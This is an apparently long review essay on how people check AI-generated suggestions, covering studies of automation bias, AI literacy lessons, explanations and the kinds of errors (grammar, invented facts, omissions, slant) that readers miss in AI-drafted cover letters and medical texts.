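Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, divide the information that supports trust into three kinds: how well the automation performs, how it works, and what its designers intended it to do. People tend to trust automation when they can understand how it works and it seems capable of doing what they want. A video about how the assistant works could therefore raise trust even if viewers learned nothing about how often it makes mistakes.

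Lee and See also argue that trust can be stable when it has several foundations and fragile when it has only one. People who knew only how to use the assistant had little to judge it by except its suggestions, and almost every screen contained mistakes, so their trust might have collapsed within minutes. The mechanism group could have seen the same mistakes and still thought the underlying process was sound. If so, the two groups should have started out similar and diverged during the 20 minutes.

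There is little direct evidence of overtrust. The survey after the task had no question about trust, and the mechanism group's higher rating for ease of use is at best a weak substitute, since a person can find a program easy to use and distrust everything it writes. One participant who had seen the longer video did connect understanding with confidence, but this was confidence in their own ability to use good suggestions and dismiss bad ones, not in the assistant.

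Other results fit poorly with the idea that the mechanism group trusted the assistant too much. Writers with too much trust would probably accept more suggestions overall, type less themselves and make fewer changes, but the groups barely differed on any of these. Such writers would probably also think the suggestions were mostly correct. Asked whether the suggestions were free of errors, the mechanism group averaged 2.13 on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), and the how-to-use group averaged 1.71. The mechanism group's higher average is consistent with too much trust, but the difference was not significant, and both groups clearly knew that the suggestions contained mistakes.

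These writers saw mistakes from the beginning, unlike participants in most of the research on complacency. The students in Berlin, for example, saw many correct diagnoses before a wrong one. So a long run of good performance wasn't what made the writers less careful. They could still have trusted the assistant too much in a subtler way, by knowing that some suggestions contained mistakes and yet reading each one a little less closely.

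A larger experiment provides little evidence that explaining how AI works generally makes people rely on it more. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 604 people to watch no video or one of three videos presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. The machine video explained how the models generate text. Each video lasted less than five minutes, and all three had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion.

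Participants then answered eight obscure factual questions, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Before choosing one of two answers, they read a response from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of its answers were correct, and half of its responses contradicted themselves, for example by saying that diving was possible and then that the authorities had banned it.

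People who saw the machine video agreed with Theta 75.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for people who saw no video. But when Theta contradicted itself, those who had seen the machine video agreed with 57% of its responses, compared with an average of 62% across all groups. They agreed with consistent responses slightly more often than average. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of language models as machines may help people stay vigilant.

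Explaining the mechanism made people respond more strongly to a visible flaw, which is almost the opposite of a backfire effect. The effect is small, and the researchers did not find that wrong answers made people more cautious than right ones. Half of the inconsistent responses gave the correct answer, so distrusting them would not by itself make people more accurate. It is still hard to see why an explanation would create general overtrust in one experiment but not in another with over twelve times as many people.

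How well people catch errors may depend more on the impression an explanation gives of the tool than on the mechanism it describes. Chen and colleagues presented language models as nothing more than engineered systems, which could lower people's expectations. Rismani and colleagues explained how a specific product generates and filters its suggestions, which could make it appear carefully designed. The tasks also differed, since a contradiction affects whether an answer makes sense, but writing "has" instead of "have" doesn't make a sentence less useful in a letter.

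### Feeling that one understands

People often think they understand a mechanism until they have to explain it, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they tested it. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding and rated how well they understood 48 items, including zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required real knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell after they had tried to explain. Participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their understanding of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

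*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* reviews reasons why people overestimate what they have learned from online explanations. One is that people who understand something at one level, such as what they can observe, assume they also understand the mechanism beneath it. Writers who have seen a neat account of drafts, filters and suggestions might similarly feel ready to judge the assistant's output without having learned anything that helps them do so.

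The mechanism group may not have been the only one with this feeling, because the how-to-use video could have produced the same illusion. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, and may feel that the instructions have answered the question.

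But the quiz may have broken the illusion for one group. Before writing, everyone answered questions about filtering and about which model received their instructions. The how-to-use group had never heard about either, and most of them got these questions wrong or said they didn't know. Rozenblit and Keil's participants lost confidence after a similar experience. Perhaps the quiz reminded the how-to-use group that they didn't understand the assistant, and this made them more suspicious of its suggestions. One of them said in the interview that they needed to know where the assistant got its information. If so, the quiz raised vigilance among the people who had seen the shorter video, and the longer video did not reduce anyone's vigilance.

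This explanation is speculative, because Rismani and colleagues did not ask participants how well they thought they understood the system. It would be easy to test by giving half of each group the quiz after the letter instead of before it. Like the overtrust explanation, it also has to assume that people read less carefully, because overestimating how well one understands a machine does not make a spelling mistake harder to see.

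### Attention to meaning, effort and fatigue

Rismani and colleagues also suggest that people who learned about the mechanism may have focused more on the content of the suggestions and less on spelling and grammar. The longer video would have encouraged this, because its examples showed how a draft or an instruction changes what a suggestion says. In the interviews, people in both groups said they chose suggestions that were relevant and sounded like them.

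The mechanism group also tended to write more detailed instructions. One writer asked the assistant to "emphasize and weave" together several roles they had held, while a typical instruction from the other group was to use positive language. The researchers describe this difference as modest, with several cases among 315 instructions.

There is little evidence that these writers exchanged some correctness for better content. Their letters scored 3.83 for relevance, against 3.67 for the other group, but that small gap could easily be chance, and they scored slightly lower for flow and tone. A five-point scale may be too coarse to detect a small gain. The writers may also have paid more attention to content without improving it.

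Participants may also have had good reason not to correct every sentence. Doing so takes time, and they had at most 20 minutes to write a letter that no employer would read. Rismani and colleagues accept that what looks like weaker oversight may be a reasonable adaptation to such a task. Moray and Inagaki had earlier raised the same objection to experiments on complacency.

This would explain why both groups accepted some mistakes, but it doesn't explain why one group accepted more. The deadline, the letter and the imaginary employer were the same for everyone. The mechanism group would have needed some reason to think that checking was less worthwhile, and that brings us back to trust. The sensible strategy might also have been to accept a useful sentence and repair it, which takes less effort than looking for a perfect one. In that case the mechanism group should have made more repairs,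 and the final letters should have been equally correct. The researchers' measure of editing was almost identical in the two groups, and the letters were not equally correct. (It was a crude measure, which counted characters deleted soon after an acceptance and could not distinguish a corrected verb from a change of mind.)

The longer video may also have made people tired or less attentive. Rismani and colleagues point out that the extra five minutes didn't create time pressure, because everybody had the same amount of time to write. But one quiz result suggests that some participants' attention may have slipped before they started writing. The quiz asked whether the assistant did not rely on AI, which tested the easiest fact in either video. All 24 people in the how-to-use group answered correctly, but 5 of the 24 in the mechanism group did not. The researchers think these people misread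 the negative wording, and list the length of the video among the possible reasons. If the length made people careless with a quiz question, it could also have made them careless with the assistant's suggestions a few minutes later.

If the longer video had tired the mechanism group, it should have affected more than how they handled mistakes in suggestions, and there is little sign of that. They wrote the more elaborate instructions, and their letters were just as clear. The video was also only five minutes longer. But the experiment can't rule out fatigue, because only one group watched a nine-minute video. Chen and colleagues kept their videos to a similar length and found that learning the mechanism made people more sensitive to flaws. We might expect that result if video length caused the worse performance in the other experiment, but the tasks were too different for one comparison to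 settle the question.

### An explanation that left out the failures

The remaining explanation is the longer video's content, which taught viewers that the software filters the model's suggestions. The two groups' quiz answers differed most clearly on this fact. The filter removed duplicates and blocked content but did not check grammar. A viewer could easily assume that it also removed the worst suggestions.

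If so, people who knew about the filter should have accepted more mistakes than people who did not, whichever video they had seen. About five people in the how-to-use group answered the filtering question correctly, and about five in the mechanism group did not. Rismani and colleagues do not report how many mistakes these people accepted compared with the rest of their groups, which would be informative even though the numbers are too small for a firm conclusion. The mechanism group rated the suggestions as slightly more free of errors, which fits the idea. But the mistakes were in plain view, so a writer who believed that the filter removed bad grammar should have dropped the belief after two or three screens.

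The lesson probably didn't help because it didn't cover how the assistant fails. Participants could already recognise a wrong verb without knowing anything about language models. They needed to remember to look for one while thinking about what to write next, and the longer video didn't include that reminder. Telling them that two of every five suggestions would contain a mistake in the first few words would probably have helped much more, even without explaining how the assistant works.

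The lack of a benefit is fairly easy to understand, but the apparent harm is harder to explain. Overtrust, the quiz, a tiring video, a misunderstood filter and chance could each have contributed. The evidence against a general rise in acceptance makes the simplest version of overtrust unlikely. The data give little reason to prefer any one of the other explanations.

A better experiment would compare several videos of equal length. One could explain the mechanism, another could show typical mistakes without explanation, and a third could spend the extra five minutes on something irrelevant, such as the history of the cover letter. If the irrelevant video did as much harm as the mechanism video, fatigue would be the likely cause. Participants would also rate their trust and understanding, and the researchers would check whether each planted mistake remained in the final letter.

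Such an experiment would need more people. If the true effect on the faulty share of accepted suggestions is as large as the one Rismani and colleagues observed, a two-sided test would need about 49 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the effect is half as large, which is quite possible because small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate its size, the test would need about 190 per group.

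Some of the work would need no new participants. The platform recorded when each writer requested, accepted and edited suggestions, and researchers could use those records to check when the two groups began to differ. If they differed from the first screen, the longer video may have tired people or misled them about the filter. If the difference grew gradually, the how-to-use group may have been losing trust in the assistant.

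## Do other studies find that knowing more about AI improves checking?

The cover-letter experiment tested one assistant, one kind of mistake and 48 people. To find out whether its result holds elsewhere, researchers have to teach people something about an AI system, then count how many of its wrong outputs and how many of its right ones they reject. Few experiments do this, and research on AI literacy often measures understanding instead. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), for example, describes a lesson in which students trained language models themselves. Before the lesson, their explanations of why models write nonsense included 37 mentions of misconceptions, such as the idea that the model mistranslates from English into Finnish. Afterwards there were 10. The students had clearly learned something, but students who can explain why a model writes nonsense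 may still fail to catch it in their own work.

### Learning the mechanism

Rismani and colleagues took their distinction between functional and structural models from the 2012 experiment by Kulesza and colleagues. In it, 62 people used an internet radio program that chose songs for them and let them correct its choices, for instance by telling it to prefer "garage rock". Thirty-two had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. The other 30 had the same tutorial plus 15 minutes on how the program determined which artists were similar and where its descriptions of music came from. Everyone then used the program at home for several days.

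People who had the extra lesson were better at choosing the action that would produce a given change in the music, both on the first day and on the fifth. The others, who used the system without the lesson, didn't improve their scores significantly. But their average confidence in their understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, almost as high as that of the people who had the lesson.

The two groups in this experiment did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the songs (p = .129), although Rismani and colleagues cite it as evidence that structural teaching makes users more satisfied. Whichever tutorial they had attended, people whose understanding had improved most over the five days were a little more satisfied, but the improvement explained only about 6% of the variation in satisfaction, and the relationship narrowly missed significance.

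The experiment also has little to do with catching errors. A bad song is one the listener dislikes, so the listener notices it without help. Like Kieras and Bovair's diagram, the lesson taught people how to correct a problem they had already noticed.

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came closer to testing how well people check a model in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). In a series of experiments, about 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Some could see which features of an apartment the model used and how much weight it gave to each, while others saw only the predicted price. People who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting what price it would give. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers thought the extra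 information had probably overloaded them.

This is the closest parallel to the cover-letter result, and it comes from a far larger sample, but the cause may be different. The model's workings stayed on the screen while people made their estimates, so studying the weights may have distracted them from an odd feature of the apartment. A video that ends before the writing starts can't distract people in that way. When Chen and colleagues showed people a video on how language models generate text, the video made them slightly more responsive to contradictions.

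### People who already know about AI

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2023) measured what 9,000 adults in nine countries already knew about AI, and gave them an aircraft-identification task with advice from an AI system or a person. According to Puppart and Aru's summary in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), people with more background knowledge of AI were less likely to follow the AI's advice too much or too little. The relationship was not linear. Those with the least experience leaned slightly towards rejecting the AI's advice, those who knew a little were prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

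This curve may not apply to the cover-letter experiment, even though a nine-minute video might move a novice from knowing nothing to knowing a little. Horowitz and Kahn compared different people, and those who know a lot about AI probably also differ in education, profession and confidence with numbers. Any of these could affect how they treat advice.

An older medical study has the same weakness. Puppart and Aru report that Jacobs and colleagues (2021) found clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched an AI recommendation than those who were "extremely familiar" with it. Matching is only good when the recommendation is right, so this result doesn't show that the familiar clinicians were better at spotting wrong recommendations. They may have been readier to reject any advice.

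Other studies suggest that knowing more doesn't always help. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) reports that people followed a wrong recommendation even when they could usually do the task without help, had information showing that the system's confidence was very low, and had the expertise to understand that information. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a more recent study in which ChatGPT users with higher AI literacy overestimated their own performance more than novices did. People who believe their work is correct have less reason to check it, although overestimating one's performance isn't the same as accepting a wrong answer.

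### Courses and short lessons

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, tested people with much more training. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases.

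These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free recommendations. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, these physicians were right in about 62% of the cases with errors. So the course did not fully protect them from the errors, although they still reached the correct diagnosis in most cases.

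The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it. Untrained physicians might have done much worse, or equally well. An earlier trial by the same group has the same limitation. In its registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, Akhtar et al. (2025) planned to train all the doctors and vary only their access to the chatbot. LUMS, the university in Lahore where Qazi works, reports that among the 58 physicians in that trial, those with GPT-4o averaged 71% and those with conventional resources averaged 43%. This large gap still indicates how much worse a physician could do by becoming too suspicious of a chatbot that is usually right.

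Puppart and Aru did vary the teaching, by randomly assigning 36 students in their last year at Estonian high schools to read one of two texts. Nineteen spent about four minutes reading a text that explained how ChatGPT predicts the next token, illustrated its limitations with screenshots of real mistakes, and gave advice on using it well. The other 17 read only a general introduction. Each student then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

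The students who had read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the other group. This difference could easily be chance, because with so few students the figures are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 27 percentage points to an increase of about 13. The effect on ChatGPT's correct answers was clearer. Students who had read the longer text rejected 36.8% of these, compared with 19.1% in the other group (p = .025). Across both kinds of answer, they decided correctly about 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% in the other group.

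That comparison is rather kind to the lesson, because ChatGPT was wrong half the time and suspicion was often justified. If it had been right on 19 puzzles out of 20 and the students had rejected right and wrong answers at the same rates, the taught group would have decided correctly 63% of the time and the others 79%. (In practice, students who kept seeing correct answers might have become less suspicious.)

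The students may have missed errors partly because they couldn't solve the puzzles themselves. When students in either group rejected a wrong answer, they chose a solution from four options, and they were right in only 22 of 69 cases. Guessing would have produced about 17. Knowing that ChatGPT makes mistakes doesn't help much if a person can't tell whether a particular line of reasoning is wrong. Students who took longer over their decisions accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, so thinking for longer didn't clearly improve their judgement.

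A similar text worked better in a study two years earlier. According to Puppart and Aru, Morrill and Noetel (2023) found that a five-minute text on AI made people less likely both to accept wrong advice and to reject right advice. The two results conflict, and neither gives much reason to expect that a few minutes of reading will reliably help.

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a longer, more practical lesson in a study of 116 French students, most aged 13 to 15. Seventy-six attended a two-hour workshop on how language models generate text, why they can produce wrong answers, and why a fluent answer still needs checking. They discussed common problems in chatbot answers, then practised judging whether a prompt was likely to get a satisfactory reply, trying it, evaluating the reply, and revising the prompt if necessary. Two days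 later, they and the 40 students who had not attended did six science exercises with a chatbot.

Each exercise came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information, so the chatbot would probably give a vague or incomplete answer. Students from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other students. They accepted nearly as many complete prompts as the others did (74.4% and 79.2%). When they used an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Their opinion of whether the chatbot's answer was correct also depended more on whether the prompt was complete. Their final answers scored 11.4 out of 20 on average, about one point higher than the other group's.

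These are some of the most encouraging results for AI literacy, but they have weaknesses. The school's timetable determined which classes attended, so the groups may have differed from the start. Twenty-seven students who attended the workshop missed the test, and they may have been less conscientious than those who took it. Clerc and colleagues analysed students' judgements of the chatbot's answers only for exercises in which the students had used the suggested prompt. The workshop group had rejected more of the incomplete prompts, so the two groups' judgements are harder to compare.

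The workshop also combined an explanation of the mechanism, information about failures, and practice, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. Clerc and colleagues think the workshop strengthened the link between noticing a problem and doing something about it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a similar definition of good reliance on AI, in which a person has to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and then act on the difference. The students' ratings of how well they knew and trusted AI tools were almost unrelated to their scores (r = .01), which is another reason not to judge a course by asking people how much they learned.

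### Learning where a system fails

In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied how people learn an AI system's **error boundary**, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. In a simulated inspection task, people worked better with a system whose errors followed a simple and consistent rule. For example, a person can learn to overrule a machine that is wrong about every small blue object. Learning when to overrule it is much harder if it is wrong about only some of them, either at random or when several other conditions apply.

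A written warning can also teach people where an AI system becomes unreliable. According to Puppart and Aru, Chiang and Yin found in 2021 that a short text on how an AI system's performance drops on unfamiliar data significantly reduced over-reliance. Such a text describes failure in fairly general terms, but it gives people something to look for.

Language models are harder to describe in this way because they handle many kinds of tasks. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) grouped a system's errors automatically, had a language model describe each group, and taught the descriptions to users. The lessons made people more accurate at classifying images with an AI aid, but not at answering exam questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo.

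Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons had failed for the language model. They measured each error pattern's coverage, which is the share of all the model's errors that fall within the pattern, and its error ratio, which is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones. A pattern with low coverage hardly matters, and teaching one with a low error ratio would lead people to reject mostly right answers. They considered a pattern worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that at least one in three answers within the pattern was wrong.

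On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such patterns, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%. A lesson on GPT-4o would be shorter and easier to remember, but it would leave out almost 90% of the model's errors. If this trend continues, knowing these patterns will become less useful as models improve, because the remaining errors will have less in common. The automatic method that Mozannar and colleagues used also described known patterns rather poorly, so their users may have learned slightly inaccurate lessons.

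Stringham and colleagues then repeated the teaching with 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. This time, participants said whether they would use the AI for each exam question, without having to answer it themselves. After the lesson, 18 of the 20 predicted the model's failures better, and the average improvement was large.

However, the study had no untaught group, and people saw the same questions both times, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Accuracy at predicting failure rose from 13% to 87% on questions about general facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. People seem to have applied some descriptions to the wrong questions.

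Predicting that a model will do badly on a topic is also different from finding the mistake in an answer. Such predictions help someone decide whether to ask a chatbot at all. A person using one to write a letter has usually decided already and has to judge individual sentences, some of which will be fine even on topics where the assistant is weak.

Telling people to be suspicious of AI without teaching them what to look for may make their checking worse. TRR 318, a German research centre on explainable AI, summarises experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images using AI advice that was designed to get worse over time. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. The Estonian students' extra rejections of correct answers look like a similar problem.

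### Explanations of single answers

An AI system can also explain each output as it appears. The explanation might show the user where the reasoning goes wrong, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations could lead people to trust a model's predictions when they shouldn't.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI advice was right 75% of the time. Some people saw only an overall recommendation, while others also saw separate advice based on each type of data, with explanations. The extra information raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 67.8% to 77.4%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 43.8% to 35.4%.

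With explanations, people's decisions to follow or override the advice improved overall from 61.8% to 66.9% correct, but only because the AI was usually right. People had become more willing to accept its advice, whether it was right or wrong. If the AI had been right half the time and people had behaved the same way, the two displays would have produced almost identical results (55.8% and 56.4%).

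In a 2023 trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, explanations also gave clinicians little protection from a biased model. McKnight's Senior Living reports that clinicians diagnosed 73.0% of cases correctly without AI. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations, but the difference between those two declines was not statistically significant. More recently, Columbia University researchers found that an explanation could make physicians more deferential. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the deference was particularly strong when physicians read a language model's explanation before forming their own judgement.

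Explanations sometimes help people reject wrong answers. In a series of experiments, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had 731 people find the exit from mazes with a simulated AI. They varied how difficult the mazes and explanations were and how much people could earn. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises their result as showing that explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

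An explanation that makes an answer easier to check can therefore make checking worthwhile, even if the user's opinion of the AI stays the same. For example, when a route through a maze is highlighted, a person can see where it runs into a wall. A paragraph of plausible reasoning may make checking harder, because the reader has to check the paragraph as well as the answer.

The same distinction may explain why references to sources seem to work better than explanations. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes research in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while sources encouraged people to rely on correct suggestions and discouraged them from accepting incorrect ones. Suppose an assistant adds "reduced average response times by 30 percent" to a job application. A note that employers like measurable achievements would make the claim more attractive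 without giving the writer any way to check it. A link to the line in the writer's old CV that mentions the figure would let them check it in seconds, and if there were no such line, they would know something was wrong.

### Changes in sensitivity and criterion

Three of these studies report how often people rejected good items and how often they rejected bad ones, so the formulas for sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) apply to them. The table uses group averages, so its last two columns are approximate. The bad items are incomplete prompts in the study by Clerc and colleagues, and wrong answers or advice in the other two.

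| | Bad items rejected | Good items rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru: introduction only | 44.1% | 19.1% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Puppart and Aru: AI literacy text | 51.3% | 36.8% | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Clerc and colleagues: no workshop | 33.3% | 20.8% | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Clerc and colleagues: workshop | 48.5% | 25.6% | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*: overall advice | 43.8% | 32.2% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
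| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*: richer advice and explanations | 35.4% | 22.6% | 0.38 | 0.56 |

Every group was poor at telling good from bad. The highest d′ of any group was about a third of the 2.12 for the invented Checker A, who caught eight errors out of ten.

The criterion (c) moved in all three studies. Both lessons made people more willing to reject things, while explanations made them more willing to accept things. Clerc and colleagues report no change in response bias, but they measured it with β, which is e raised to the power d′ × c, so a rise in d′ can hide a fall in c.

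The effect on sensitivity is less clear. Sensitivity was lower after the Estonian text, higher after the French workshop, and almost unchanged by the explanations. Clerc and colleagues tested their difference and found that it could be due to chance (p = .150), and an experiment with 36 students is too small to show much about sensitivity.

In both teaching studies, people who had a lesson accepted somewhat fewer bad items. The clearest harm was that the Estonian students also rejected more good ones. These results fit better with an effect that depends on what people learn than with a general backfire. General information about AI and its fallibility seems mainly to change how suspicious people are. Lessons that describe recognisable failures or have people practise judging prompts and answers look more promising, but the evidence for them comes from small or non-randomised studies. It is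 still possible that none of these lessons makes people much better at telling good items from bad. None of these studies tested a lesson on how AI works against a lesson on its failures in the same task.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* points out that most research on overreliance has used multiple-choice decisions, in which an answer is either right or wrong. The Estonian students had to accept or reject ChatGPT's answer. A writer can keep half of a sentence and change the rest, so being too suspicious does less harm. But a writer who has just improved the wording of a sentence may also feel that they have checked it.

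## Which errors do people miss in text that AI has drafted?

Someone who polishes a suggested sentence has at least read it, but close reading reveals only some kinds of error. Suppose an AI assistant drafts part of a job application for someone who has spent three years answering customers' calls. The draft could go wrong in several ways.

| Kind of error | Example | What the writer needs in order to notice it |
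|---|---|---|
| Spelling or grammar | "I am use to working shifts" | The words on the page |
| False fact or invented source | "I reduced average response times by 30 percent" | A memory, a record or the source itself |
| Omission | The advert asks for a driving licence, and the letter never mentions one | An idea of what the letter ought to contain |
| Slant | The writer meant to stress patience, but the letter is mostly about sales | A memory of what they thought before they saw the suggestions |

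### Mistakes in plain sight

Some early research on how writing aids change what people catch used spelling checkers. In an experiment published in 2005, Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, and his colleagues asked 65 students to improve a business letter in Microsoft Word, 37 with the spelling and grammar checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that the checker underlined, five that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out", and five correct passages that it underlined by mistake.

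The checker helped with the errors it underlined, and students with low verbal test scores caught up with the high scorers on these. But both groups also made commission errors, spoiling correct passages because the checker had underlined them. On the errors it didn't underline, the high scorers did much better than the low scorers when the checker was off. When it was on, the high scorers missed nearly twice as many of these errors and did no better than the low scorers.

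The high scorers who worked without the checker showed that people of that ability could find many of the unmarked errors. Those with the checker probably searched less, perhaps because they assumed that a passage without a wavy line was correct. Skitka's students similarly missed events that their aid did not flag.

Government Technology reported figures from an earlier stage of the research, with 33 undergraduates. High scorers made an average of 5 errors without the software and 16 with it, while low scorers made 12.3 without it and 17 with it. These totals exaggerate the harm a checker would do in an ordinary letter, because the researchers deliberately included many passages where it was wrong.

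Language models now make few mistakes of this kind. The AI-generated texts in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, for instance, were largely grammatically correct, and Rismani and colleagues had to plant the mistakes in their cover-letter experiment. The errors that remain in AI drafts are therefore mostly false facts, omissions and slant, which readers can't find just by reading the sentence more closely.

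### Reading for meaning

People can miss even a visible error because they read for meaning and don't examine every letter. In 1976, the psychologist Alice Healy asked people to circle every "t" in a passage, and they missed it especially often in the word "the". Skilled readers recognise such a common word without attending to its letters, a useful habit that proofreaders have to work against.

Readers can overlook false statements in a similar way. In 1981, Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", although they knew the ark was Noah's. Moses fits the general sense of the question well enough that people don't compare the name with what they remember. A writer could accept the invented 30 percent in the same way, because the sentence suits the letter and they have no particular reason to check the figure against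 memory.

Vague or clumsy prose can suggest that a human author didn't know the subject well, but fluent AI text lacks this warning sign. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written a short opinion piece with an AI assistant. One of them said that the vocabulary and sentences sounded like those of somebody who had researched the topic, and "that's why I kinda started believing in it". Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) makes the same point about chatbots, which still encourage people to assume that polished answers are correct.

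### Doctors checking replies to patients

A doctor who checks an AI-drafted reply to a patient has professional knowledge and a strong reason to be careful. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors do this in a simulation, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes in some detail. Twenty primary-care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed AI drafts of replies to 18 patients and edited them before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

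- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four drafts.

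Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% left each error in, so at least four doctors must have edited each faulty draft and still missed its error. Edits to a draft are therefore poor evidence that somebody has checked it.

Only five doctors caught the ketoacidosis. General advice about stomach viruses can be accurate, so a doctor who read only the draft reply might find nothing to correct. The evidence against the draft was in the parent's description of the child. Catching the error took most of the work the draft was supposed to save, because the doctor had to make a diagnosis from that description and compare it with the draft.

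These results are worrying, but they don't show how much of the problem the AI drafts caused. The study had no comparison group of doctors writing replies from scratch, some of whom might have missed the same signs. The doctors also knew that no real patient would receive their answers. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use, so most were unaware of how much they had missed.

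Doctors in ordinary practice often don't use the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system used only 19.4% of them. Many faulty drafts therefore never reach a patient, but this figure doesn't show whether the professionals were good at spotting them.

### Rare errors

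Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. But more than one in five drafts contained a serious error, and errors may be much rarer in everyday use.

People are more likely to miss things that seldom appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 by having people look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. After later experiments, Wolfe's group attributed most of this increase to people becoming less willing to report a tool, rather than less able to tell whether one was there.

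If people miss a larger share of errors in drafts when errors are rare, as they do with targets in Wolfe's pictures, each remaining error becomes harder to catch as assistants improve. The total number of missed errors can still fall a lot. In 1,000 pictures, people would miss 35 targets if there were 500 to find, but only 3 if there were 10. These figures come from searches for objects, where everything a person needs is in view. A reader who has to consult a record to find an error might do worse, however common errors are.

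### What a draft leaves out

An omission leaves nothing on the page for the reader to notice, and omissions seem to be more common than invented details in AI-written medical documents. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists a 2026 evaluation of clinical summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which 2 of 100 summaries contained invented information and 25 left out something relevant. In an evaluation of a smaller model, the counts were 1 and 6 for 50 notes.

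*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a much larger evaluation that found a smaller gap. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians examine 12,999 sentences of AI-generated clinical notes. The rate of invented information was 1.47%, and the rate of omissions was 3.45%. The clinicians judged that 44% of the inventions could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. These studies are hard to compare because a summary has to leave things out, and reviewers can disagree about what it should have included.

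Doctors do notice some omissions. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from 10 doctors on AI summaries of their patients' records. The comments were mostly positive, but when doctors reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than made-up information. They could report only the omissions they had noticed, so the real number may be higher.

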